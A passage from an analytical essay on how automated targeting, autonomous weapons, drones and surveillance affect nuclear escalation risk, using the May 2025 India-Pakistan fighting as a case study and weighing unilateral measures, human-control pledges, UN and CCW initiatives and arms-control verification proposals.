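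Automated targeting could cause more mistakes simply by increasing the number of strikes. Suppose one strike in 1,000 hits something with a nuclear role that the attacker didn't know about. At 300 strikes a day, the chance of at least one such mistake on the first day is 26 per cent. If software allowed 1,000 strikes a day, the chance would be 63 per cent. To keep the risk at 26 per cent, the software would have to make this kind of mistake less than a third as often per strike.

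Software might achieve that if its users gave it a good list of places to avoid. But governments keep the details of their nuclear command systems secret, so an opponent's list would probably be incomplete. Missiles such as China's DF-26 would be the hardest cases, because they can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and even perfect image recognition could not reveal which was inside.

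### When autonomous systems face each other

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer consider a crisis in which two countries' autonomous weapons watch each other at close range. Each side would want its machines to react within seconds, because waiting for a human decision could mean losing them. One machine might then mistake reflected sunlight for a missile launch and fire. The other side's machines would fire back, and a battle could start before either government knew about it.

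Each side can test its own software, but rivals will not usually test their weapons against each other, so neither knows in advance how the two systems will interact. Stock exchanges can halt trading when automated systems interact badly, as in the flash crash of 2010, but two armed forces at war have no common authority to stop the fighting.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, linked alarms turned a small event into a dangerous one. A bear entered the grounds of a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off alarms across the region. Trinkunas and Lin recount in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the wrong alarm sounded at Volk airfield in Wisconsin, indicating that war had begun. An officer recognised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off, but faster automated links might not have given him enough time.

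In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that leaders who fear losing quickly to a faster opponent may feel pressure to attack first or to give their own machines more freedom. But militaries also want to control their weapons, and commanders have reason to distrust a system that might start a war by itself. They can therefore choose not to give machines this much freedom, which could prevent the scenario that Altmann and Sauer describe.

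*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a war game set in a future crisis in East Asia. Both sides had advanced autonomous systems, and players could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of the systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed the level of autonomy to show resolve. The researchers concluded that crewed forces might deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones.

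A single game can show a possible route to war, but not how likely it is. The result also depends on the rules and scenario, as it did in the nuclear games played by language models. The RAND finding about resolve is still worrying. Giving machines more freedom sends a strong signal because it makes the situation harder to control.

A battle between conventionally armed machines, however rapid, would turn nuclear only if leaders decided to use nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear use would be much greater if the battle destroyed warning systems or nuclear forces before leaders understood what had started it.

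### War provoked by a third party

The idea of catalytic war dates from the Cold War, when strategists worried that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other and escape unharmed, as a catalyst does in a chemical reaction. No such war happened, but Johnson argues that one has become more plausible because drones and the tools for cyber attacks and fabricating information are much easier to obtain than nuclear weapons.

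A catalytic war might develop in four steps:

1. A third party waits for a crisis between two nuclear-armed states.
2. It fakes a threat, interferes with a warning system, or carries out an attack that appears to come from one of them.
3. The victim blames its rival and puts its forces on alert.
4. The rival sees the alert as preparation for war and responds.

In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reacted on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. The incident shows that a fake story can provoke a senior official, but the exchange was still far from starting a war. The two countries were not in a crisis with each other, and a public denial was enough to end the matter.

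Any single attempt to start a catalytic war is unlikely to work, because all four steps would have to succeed. If each step had a one in five chance, an attempt would succeed about once in 600 times. But fake stories are easy to produce, and 100 independent attempts would have about a 15 per cent chance of at least one success. The real chances are unknown, and governments would probably become more suspicious after the first few attempts. The danger is greatest when two governments already expect an attack, since they may not wait for a denial.

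Most terrorist groups could not carry out a sophisticated attack on a warning system, but a group does not need advanced technology to bring two nuclear powers into conflict. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and two weeks later India and Pakistan were firing missiles at each other. India accused Pakistan of backing the gunmen. Pakistan denied it and suggested that India had staged the attack. If the gunmen were acting independently, this is the closest recent example of a third party setting off a conflict between nuclear-armed states.

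### Losing a drone and losing a pilot

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the presence of a crew explains this kind of difference. He recruited national security professionals for crisis wargames in which an opponent shot down an American military aircraft and the players planned a response. The aircraft was a drone in some games and had a crew in others. He assigned the two versions at random and kept the rest of the scenario the same. He also ran survey experiments with military officers to check the results.

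He expected the loss of a drone to provoke less retaliation because officials would feel less anger and see less need to weaken the opponent or protect their country's reputation. The games supported this argument, which he calls "remote-controlled restraint". The argument also fits a real case from 2019. After Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million, President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, so price alone does not determine the response.

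The random assignment makes these games better evidence about the effect of a crew than a comparison of real incidents. The Russian jet and drone that Turkey shot down differed in more than whether they had a crew, and Turkey shot them down at different times. But the participants knew they were in an exercise, and the games covered only the loss of one American aircraft. They do not show how a government would react to losing a drone that was protecting its missile submarines, or to a drone attack on its nuclear forces.

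Drones may also cause more incidents, because leaders are more willing to send them into dangerous places. Suppose that a country retaliates seriously 30 per cent of the time when it loses a crewed aircraft, but only 10 per cent of the time when it loses a drone. If it switched to drones and lost three times as many aircraft as a result, it would retaliate just as often as before. Whether drones reduce the overall danger therefore depends on how much more often governments use them, which the games do not measure.

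### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025 is the best recent test of these ideas. It was the first time either country had used drones to cause damage in the other on a large scale, and the first time India had used cruise missiles against Pakistan. The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructs the fighting in *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), but his account is provisional because both governments made claims that outsiders could not confirm.

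| Time | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Early on 7 May | Struck nine sites it linked to militant groups, with cruise missiles, precision artillery and other weapons | Probably shot down several Indian aircraft |
| Night of 7 May and next morning | Responded with drone attacks on air defences, including a radar in Lahore | Sent drones and missiles to 15 places, according to India; Pakistan denied this |
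| Night of 8 May | Sent drones against four air defence sites | Sent more drones, with no clear effect |
| Night of 9 May and early on 10 May | Struck at least 11 sites, including airbases, with missiles and drones | Fired short-range ballistic missiles and larger drones at Indian bases |

Fewer than 200 people died, many of them in artillery fire along the line that divides Kashmir. Neither side appears to have sent crewed aircraft into the other's airspace.

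The drone attacks seem to have made the fighting less deadly and more confusing. One Indian drone attack injured four Pakistani soldiers and, according to Pakistan, killed a civilian. A large bombing raid might have killed or injured far more people. Drones also let both governments respond without sending in pilots.

But Pakistan's denial of its first drone attack also led many Pakistanis to see India's response as unprovoked. Some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately that their government should already have hit back. In this case, secrecy about a drone attack may have increased the pressure to escalate, although Lin-Greenberg suggests that governments can limit escalation by keeping the loss of a drone secret.

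India's limited responses also gave it a military advantage. Its Harpy and Harop drones can home in on radar signals, and each radar they damaged left Pakistan more exposed to a larger attack. India could reasonably describe the drone strikes as proportionate, while Pakistani commanders could reasonably see them as preparation for something worse. On 10 May, Indian missiles reached several Pakistani airbases.

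Both sides launched many drones. McClafferty mentions swarm tactics, but there is little public evidence that the drones coordinated with one another. Indian newspapers described many of Pakistan's drones as basic models, perhaps meant to confuse radars and reveal the positions of air defences. The conflict therefore provides more evidence about cheap drones and precise missiles than about advanced autonomy.

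### Strikes near Pakistan's nuclear sites

The most dangerous strike was probably the one on Nur Khan, an airbase near Islamabad. It shares a large military area with the Strategic Plans Division, which is responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Clary says the division's offices are more than a kilometre from the base, so India did not hit them. Pakistan's leaders might still have wondered whether India would strike the offices next.

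The damage is also disputed. In Reuters interviews carried by BusinessWorld, one official who visited the base the next day said the attack had destroyed two roofs and hit the hangar of a refuelling aircraft, which was flying at the time. A senior Indian officer said it had hit an operations command centre. A hangar is an ordinary conventional target, but a strike on a command centre so close to the nuclear planners is more likely to look like an attempt to cut off the country's leaders.

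India's intentions are unclear too. McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from India and Pakistan. One former Indian officer said striking close to a nuclear site sent a message that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Other former Indian officers said the attack was not aimed at nuclear facilities. These statements could both be true, since India may have wanted to show that it could hit a nuclear site without intending to hit one. But Pakistan had to work out what India meant while missiles were still landing.

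According to another rumour, India had hit an alleged nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near the Sargodha airbase. India attacked the airbase and damaged its runway, but it denied striking the hills. Clary found very little evidence for the claim, which relied on videos of uncertain origin and false reports of radiation leaks. At least one of the videos came from a different conflict.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's declared nuclear facilities. Some of McClafferty's interviewees said the agreement held throughout the fighting. But it does not cover ordinary airbases, even those near nuclear command posts or those hosting aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons.

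American officials probably began to fear nuclear war before the attack on Nur Khan, although many accounts suggest that the attack caused their fear. According to CNN's reporting, which Clary follows, Vice President Vance called Prime Minister Modi at about 9.30 in the evening on 9 May, Indian time, after receiving "alarming intelligence". That was several hours before the strike. Clary suggests that the United States may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces. The Wall Street Journal reported that the concern was about an Indian BrahMos missile. The attack on Nur Khan may then have increased American fears.

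Pakistan also sent an ambiguous signal. On the morning of 10 May, its military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees decisions about nuclear weapons. About three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. The military's announcement may have been a warning to India, a way to get American help, or both.

### Why the fighting stopped

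American diplomacy and a military hotline gave both sides a way to stop fighting. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief at about eight in the morning, Pakistan time, and seems to have obtained agreement to a ceasefire then or soon afterwards. The Indian officer did not answer Pakistan's first hotline call. The two militaries spoke at 1.15 and 3.30 in the afternoon, Indian time, and agreed to stop at five.

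Each government could also claim a victory. India had struck deep inside Pakistan, and Pakistan had apparently shot down Indian aircraft and fired back. Pakistan agreed to stop before it could have properly assessed the damage from its final attacks. Clary thinks this damage was slight. The uncertainty may therefore have helped end the fighting, because Pakistani leaders could believe they had restored deterrence.

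The two countries disagree about who deserves credit for the ceasefire. Pakistan thanked the United States, while India insisted that the two militaries had agreed to it between themselves and that Pakistan had asked for it. Both accounts may be partly true, since Rubio seems to have prepared the agreement, which the militaries then completed over the hotline. But relying on American help is risky, since Vance had called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business" on 8 May.

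### The stability-instability paradox

The stability-instability paradox is the idea that nuclear weapons can make smaller conflicts more likely. If both governments are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel safer using conventional force. South Asian Voices (2025) describes the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan as an example. India raided Pakistani-held Kashmir in 2016, bombed undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019, and went much further in 2025.

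McClafferty reaches a similar conclusion, but warns that the next conflict could be harder to control. India believes it showed that it could punish Pakistan without causing a nuclear war, while Pakistan believes it showed that such attacks will fail, so each has a reason to act more boldly next time. Pakistani strategists also reject the paradox as a description of their policy, because they intend their nuclear weapons to deter large conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones.

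Similarly, Ukraine's strikes deep inside Russia, including the 2025 attack on Russian bombers, have not led to nuclear use. However, Trinkunas and Lin note that the Biden administration seriously feared Russian nuclear use in the autumn of 2022, which suggests the outcome may have been less certain than it looks now.

Nuclear threats may have encouraged the development of new weapons. The United States limited some of its supplies to Ukraine, partly for fear of escalation, and Ukraine responded by building its own long-range drones and cruise missiles. The United States does not control these weapons, and some of them could threaten Russian nuclear forces.

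A few conflicts without nuclear use cannot show that the risk is small. Clary counts three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear-armed states: China and the Soviet Union in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. If each had carried a 20 per cent risk of nuclear use, the chance that all three would have ended without it would still have been about 50 per cent. Very high estimates of the risk are therefore implausible, but with so few cases it is hard to tell a risk of 1 per cent from one of 10 per cent.

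### Whether technology drives escalation

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge doubts that new technology is usually the main cause of escalation. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), she examined three Cold War cases and found little support for the idea that new weapons caused escalation that governments could otherwise have avoided. Technology was more likely to affect how a political decision played out. In a 2023 talk, *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, she added that where new technology had increased the danger, policymakers had usually intended it to.

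North Korea's threat of an automatic nuclear response fits this argument, because its government chose to make the threat. So does much of the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, in which McClafferty found that most of the escalation was deliberate. India decided to strike cities in Pakistan's heartland, and later airbases, because it wanted to punish Pakistan, not because drones forced it to.

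Political choices also help determine which shared systems become targets. Acton points out that NATO has few troops in the Baltic states and would need time to send more if Russia attacked. The United States might therefore strike command systems deep inside Russia to delay the Russian advance. Stationing more troops nearby would reduce the need for those strikes, even if neither side changed its weapons, though Russia would certainly object.

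Talmadge's argument is less reassuring about accidents. In 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in peacetime, and Pakistan did not retaliate. A similar launch on the night of 9 May 2025 would have looked like part of a real attack. Her historical cases also date from when people made most battlefield decisions, so they are limited evidence about autonomous systems that interact within seconds.

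New weapons can also change which choices leaders consider. Clary notes that India and Pakistan used several systems in 2025 that neither had possessed during their 2019 crisis. Without accurate long-range missiles, India would have had to send pilots into defended airspace to hit Nur Khan, and might have decided not to try. India's leaders still made the decision, but the missiles made a riskier option look acceptable.

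## Choosing measures that restore stability

Governments can reduce many of these dangers without a rival's agreement. The most useful steps let a nuclear force survive without having to fire quickly, or remove hidden faults from warning and command systems. Agreements could also protect satellites and limit interceptors in orbit. So far, however, the main pledges concern human control over nuclear weapons, and none is legally binding.

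A state can compare measures by asking which danger each one addresses, whether it works if the rival does nothing, whether the rival can verify it, and what new danger it creates. Verification matters less for a measure that protects a state whatever others do, although a measure the rival cannot see will not calm the rival's fears.

### Steps a state can take alone

| Measure | Danger it addresses | Works if the rival does nothing? | Can the rival verify it? | New danger |
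|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weapons | Disarming strike | Yes | Mostly, from satellite images | Arms race |
| Wider dispersal | Disarming strike | Yes | Partly | Accidents, theft, and alarm if it happens suddenly |
| Separate command systems | Mistaking a conventional attack for a nuclear one | Yes, if the rival knows which systems are nuclear | Partly | Gives the rival a list of targets |
| Waiting out an attack | War caused by a false alarm | Yes, if enough weapons would survive | Only if warheads are visibly kept off missiles | Race to restore readiness in a crisis |
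| Fail-safe reviews | Accidents, false alarms and hacking | Yes | No, but it hardly needs to | Leaked findings |
| Launch on warning | Loss of missiles in silos | Yes | No | War caused by a false alarm |
| Delegated launch authority | Loss of leaders or communications | Yes | No | Unauthorised or mistaken launch |

Adding weapons is often a poor response to better counterforce, though it is the simplest. If five of 100 mobile launchers would survive an attack, doubling the force raises the number of survivors to ten. In the earlier example, decoys raised it from five to 52. Unlike decoys, the extra launchers would also force the rival to plan for a first strike by twice as many missiles.

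A state that does build more missiles can make them less tempting targets by putting one warhead on each. Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 100 silos and destroys 96 of the missiles inside. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker has used 200 warheads to destroy 96. If each carries ten, the same attack destroys 960 warheads, so striking first looks much more worthwhile.

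Keeping more launchers away from their bases can help without any new missiles. Suppose 20 of 100 launchers are always in the field, a surprise attack destroys all the others, and 41 per cent of those in the field survive. About eight launchers would be left. Keeping 40 in the field would leave about 16, and launcher movements would cause less alarm in a crisis because some launchers would always be out. But every peacetime patrol gives the rival's analysts more data on where launchers go, so crews would have to keep some hiding places for wartime and never practise there.

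### Separating nuclear and conventional command

A state could send nuclear orders and warning data through satellites and networks that are not used in conventional war. An opponent would then have less reason to attack them, and the state would benefit even if its rival kept using the same systems for nuclear and conventional operations. However, the state would have to tell the rival which systems were nuclear, and that information would also help an attacker disable them.

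Separating nuclear from conventional command systems would make attacks on the nuclear ones rarer but more frightening. In the earlier example, the inferred chance of a coming nuclear strike was only 0.2 per cent after the loss of a radar with an obvious conventional role, but 47 per cent after the loss of one with almost no such role. An accidental hit on a purely nuclear system could be very dangerous, so separation works best alongside a hotline and backup sensors.

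American policy is moving towards integrating nuclear and conventional systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy to connect sensors and commanders across all its forces, with AI helping to interpret the data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into this network. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that in October 2024 the commander of US nuclear forces saw potential in AI and data analytics "for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".

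Integration lets orders travel by more routes and lets commanders see conventional and nuclear events together. A state could keep many of these advantages and still separate its early-warning satellites, whose loss would be especially alarming.

### Waiting, launching early and delegating

Launch on warning lets a state fire silo missiles that would otherwise be destroyed. How much a state needs this option depends on the rest of its force. The hypothetical state described earlier had 260 missiles, and 93 survived the less successful attack, but only four of those were in silos. If leaders had fired all 100 silo missiles on warning, 189 missiles would have escaped destruction. Since 93 are enough for a devastating retaliation, the extra 96 hardly seem worth the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

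In the very successful attack, only 15 missiles survived, and launching on warning would have raised that to 111. A government that expected such an attack would find it much harder to wait. Protecting submarines and mobile launchers is therefore the most reliable way to make launch on warning unnecessary.

A rival cannot verify what a leader would do in the last few minutes, but it may be able to see physical barriers to a quick launch, such as warheads stored away from missiles. However, if both sides start to reunite warheads and missiles in a crisis, the side that expects to finish first may be tempted to strike. This danger is smaller if each side has some submarines at sea that do not need to take part in the race.

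Ellison and colleagues list delegating launch authority as one way to protect a second-strike force. Local commanders can then retaliate even if leaders are dead or cut off. But if 20 commanders have this authority, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of launching by mistake or without permission, the chance of at least one such launch is 2 per cent in a year and 18 per cent in ten years.

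Requiring two commanders to agree would greatly reduce the risk of a rogue launch, but it would help less against a false warning that reached both through the same network. Delegating launch authority deters a strike on leaders only if the rival knows about it, and a rival that knows will have more to fear whenever a communications link breaks. Backup communications and a clear line of political succession address the same problem with less risk.

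### Fail-safe reviews

NTI describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. AI undermines some of the assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgment remains central. NTI also points out that most people who build advanced AI don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert.

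A review could trace each warning to the sensors, software and training data that produced it. In the earlier example with two sensors, if the review cut the share of false alarms caused by a common fault from 10 to 1 per cent, the chance that matching alarms were real would rise from 9 to 49 per cent. About half of matching alarms would still be false, but a state could make this improvement without any rival's agreement.

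The review should also cover software outside the launch system, including tools that analyse data. In March 2026, the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's analysis of large streams of data.

States could publish their methods without revealing the faults they find. They could also state publicly which decisions they will not automate, a form of unilateral restraint that Ellison and colleagues recommend to European governments as a signal to China. The signal would be modest, since China could not check it, but sending it would require little.

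### What ended with New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and, under the treaty's counting rules, 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and banned interference with the satellites used for verification. Inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so the treaty had already lost much of its value when it expired in February 2026.

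Without New START's inspections and data, planners have to guess more about the other side's forces. They tend to guess high, which makes a larger arsenal look necessary. Renewing the treaty would not have prevented the combinations of technologies that strategists fear, however, because it did not limit drones, surveillance satellites, missile defences or software.

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up were key obstacles to prolonging the arrangement. It doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can work for three nuclear peers. One difficulty is that no set of limits can let each of the three match the other two combined. If the United States, Russia and China each had 1,000 warheads, for example, each would face 2,000.

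The wider treaty system is also in trouble. The five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus in 2026, even after its chair cut the draft back to the treaty's most basic principles. In March 2026, President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal. Perry World House still sees AI in nuclear systems as a promising subject for agreement, because many governments are worried about it and have already made modest progress.

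### What governments have promised about human control

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made the statement on nuclear weapons (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point about the need for human control.

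The pledge doesn't define human control or include a means of verification. It also covers only the final decision, not the sensing, drones or data analysis that might lead to it. A president could keep the pledge and still order a disarming strike because software had located nearly all of a rival's launchers. The rival's leader could also keep the pledge and, because of a software error, retaliate against an attack that never happened.

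Perry World House notes that governments have found a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself "relatively easy to disavow". Few of them wanted such a machine, but the pledge is still a useful barrier to fully automated retaliation. France and the United Kingdom have gone further by affirming human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" could cover warning and analysis, though the phrase does not specify how much a person may rely on a computer.

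In December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to extend the principle to every nuclear-armed state by adopting *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will maintain that control. It passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, but is not legally binding.

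RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that all the nuclear weapon states either voted against the resolution or abstained. In an earlier committee vote, the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea were among the eight countries opposed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. Britain and France opposed this text even though they accept the principle of human control.

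A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States and Russia also voted against it. The American delegation objected that it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, where governments and non-governmental organisations discussed military AI. It was the first such gathering under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

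### The Rome declaration

The July 2026 Rome declaration covers far more than launch decisions. In Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the signatories call for:

- a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems
- fail-safe reviews in nuclear-armed states
- lower alert levels, more time for decisions and a move away from launch on warning
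- an end to cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications
- negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons by an agreed date

*Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) explains that Nobel laureates and other experts, not governments, adopted the declaration. It therefore does not commit any state. A treaty would also need to define "reckless", since one government might apply the word to any AI in a warning system and another only to software that could launch a missile.

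The laureates' declaration's sections on alert levels and decision time are more useful than the proposed treaty, because a state could act on them unilaterally. The declaration has no specific proposals on tracking satellites, underwater drones, conventional counterforce or missile defence. Those technologies could still make leaders reluctant to give up launch on warning, even if they agreed with the whole declaration.

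### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Some states objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" the instrument instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They left open whether it would be legally binding.

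About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a text. Some observers suggest negotiating elsewhere. That could produce stricter rules sooner, but probably without the countries whose weapons matter most for nuclear stability.

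The decision is still a step forward, because under its previous mandate a group of government experts could only formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (UNODA, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so the drafters have some agreed material to work from.

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might do little to protect nuclear forces. The conference president said the talks should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate instead. That law is mainly about sparing civilians and limiting suffering. A nuclear missile launcher in a forest is a military target, so a drone that destroyed it without harming civilians might comply fully. An unarmed underwater drone following a submarine is not a weapon. The talks could help most with autonomous forces that face each other in a crisis,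 if the final rules require a person to approve attacks.

### What inspectors can count

Nuclear arms control has relied on objects that inspectors can see and measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable test can show what an AI system will do. Researchers are studying how these systems reach their answers, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods are not yet conclusive enough for experts to agree on the results.

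Physical violations also become easier to catch as they grow. Suppose a country has 60 sites, and inspectors visit 18 of them at random each year and recognise any violation they see. They have a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation at one site, but a 90 per cent chance if it extends to six. Inspectors lack this advantage with software, because a state could keep one forbidden program on a computer in an undeclared building and copy it to a thousand drones when war began.

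Inspectors could confirm that a dual-use sensor exists, but not how its owner will use the data. A radar satellite that maps floods can also photograph missile bases, and new software may let it detect moving vehicles without any visible change to the satellite. A sonar array can protect a country's own missile submarines or help to find a rival's.

Another difficulty is that AI may advance faster than diplomats can negotiate, as Fujimoto and Benz warn. Perry World House replies that the pace that matters is the much slower one at which armed forces can absorb AI. This argument is strong for ships, missiles and satellites but weaker for analysis software, which a military can update without buying new sensors. Agreements are therefore likely to last longer if they limit equipment or conduct rather than algorithms.

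### Proposals to limit combinations

An attack fails if one essential step fails, so a limit does not have to cover every part of a combination. Negotiators can look for the essential step that is easiest to observe. The table compares five proposals, none of which is in force between the United States, Russia and China.

| Proposal | Danger it addresses | Works if only one side complies? | Can the rival verify it? | New danger |
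|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks on nuclear command systems | Blinding and misread attacks | Partly, since it protects only the rival | Physical attacks, yes; hacking, rarely | Military equipment sheltering behind protected systems |
| Automated "firebreaks" | Rapid, unintended escalation | Yes | No | False confidence |
| Keep-out areas for submarines | Trailing and sudden attack | No | Partly | Reveals where submarines hide |
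| Limits on interceptors | Disarming strike backed by missile defence | No | Mostly, for dedicated systems | Less protection against small attacks |
| Limits on surveillance satellites | Tracking of mobile launchers | No | Number, yes; purpose, no | Less warning and weaker verification |

Countries could agree not to interfere with each other's command systems. Ellison and colleagues see space as a good subject for talks because China and Western countries share an interest in it. An attack there would risk miscalculation, and its debris would threaten everyone's satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of signs of interference with their warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war.

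A ban on physically attacking satellites would be fairly easy to monitor, because both sides track objects in orbit. Hacking would be harder to monitor, since an intruder who is only collecting intelligence may use the same access as one preparing to shut a system down. Each side would also have to give up attacks that might help it win a conventional war, so the ban would be easier to accept if states first moved their conventional communications onto other satellites.

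**Automated firebreaks.** The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes technical talks on building "firebreaks" into command systems to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. One version might require a senior officer to review any strike near a nuclear command post before targeting software could approve it. In the earlier example, 1,000 automated strikes a day produced a 63 per cent chance of accidentally hitting something with a nuclear role. A firebreak that caught nine out of ten such mistakes would reduce that chance to about 10 per cent.

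The software would need a list of places to avoid. India and Pakistan already exchange lists of nuclear facilities each year under their 1988 agreement, but a list of secret command posts would be far more sensitive. A state could instead start with the sites it already knew about. It would benefit even if its rival did nothing, because avoiding an accidental nuclear war is in its own interest. The main weakness is that commanders could switch off the restriction under pressure without the rival knowing.

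States could agree on **keep-out areas**, waters that attack submarines and underwater drones may not enter. Suppose a missile submarine leaves a port on a straight coast, and each drone can watch a four-kilometre stretch of a semicircle around the port. If drones may wait 20 kilometres from the port, about 16 can cover every route out. At 200 kilometres, it takes about 157. A modest keep-out area around a port could therefore make trailing much harder without closing a whole ocean to these vessels.

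Larger areas could cover the Russian and Chinese bastions. Detecting a hidden intruder is difficult, but a disarming search would require many intruders to operate for a long time. In Stefanick's example, ten attack submarines had about a 10 per cent chance of finding all five missile submarines within 60 days. If each attack submarine had an independent 1 per cent chance per day of being noticed, the defender would almost certainly detect at least one during those 60 days. If the daily chance were 0.1 per cent, the defender would have about a 45 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

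Politics may be a greater obstacle than verification. The United States would probably not accept an area in the South China Sea that seemed to recognise Chinese claims there, and its attack submarines have conventional missions in the same waters. China might also hesitate to mark out where its missile submarines patrol. Small areas near ports avoid some of these problems because everyone already knows where the ports are.

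**Interceptors and satellites.** Limits on missile defence have worked before. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the superpowers to a small number of ground-based interceptors and banned space-based ones, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Large radars and interceptor sites were easy to see. Interceptors in orbit would be harder to identify if they looked like other satellites, but inspectors could examine them before launch, and a force of thousands would be difficult to hide.

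The right limit on satellites depends on how many missiles would survive a first strike. In Lair and colleagues' model, the United States would need about 5,600 satellites to stop four fast-burning North Korean missiles. The same satellites could cover roughly 23 missiles from a Chinese silo field at a similar latitude. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of that field's 110 missiles, five or six would be left. A limit high enough for defence against North Korea could therefore alarm China. With a limit of 250, the satellites would cover about one Chinese missile but would be almost useless against North Korea's.

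Limits on surveillance satellites look even less promising. The satellites that might track mobile launchers also give warning of an attack and help to verify treaties, and companies operate many similar ones. It may be better to leave the satellites unrestricted and accept the rival's countermeasures, such as covered roads and decoys for mobile launchers. A treaty would then need exceptions to the usual rules against concealment. For example, crews could show their launchers at agreed times for inspectors to count, then hide them again.
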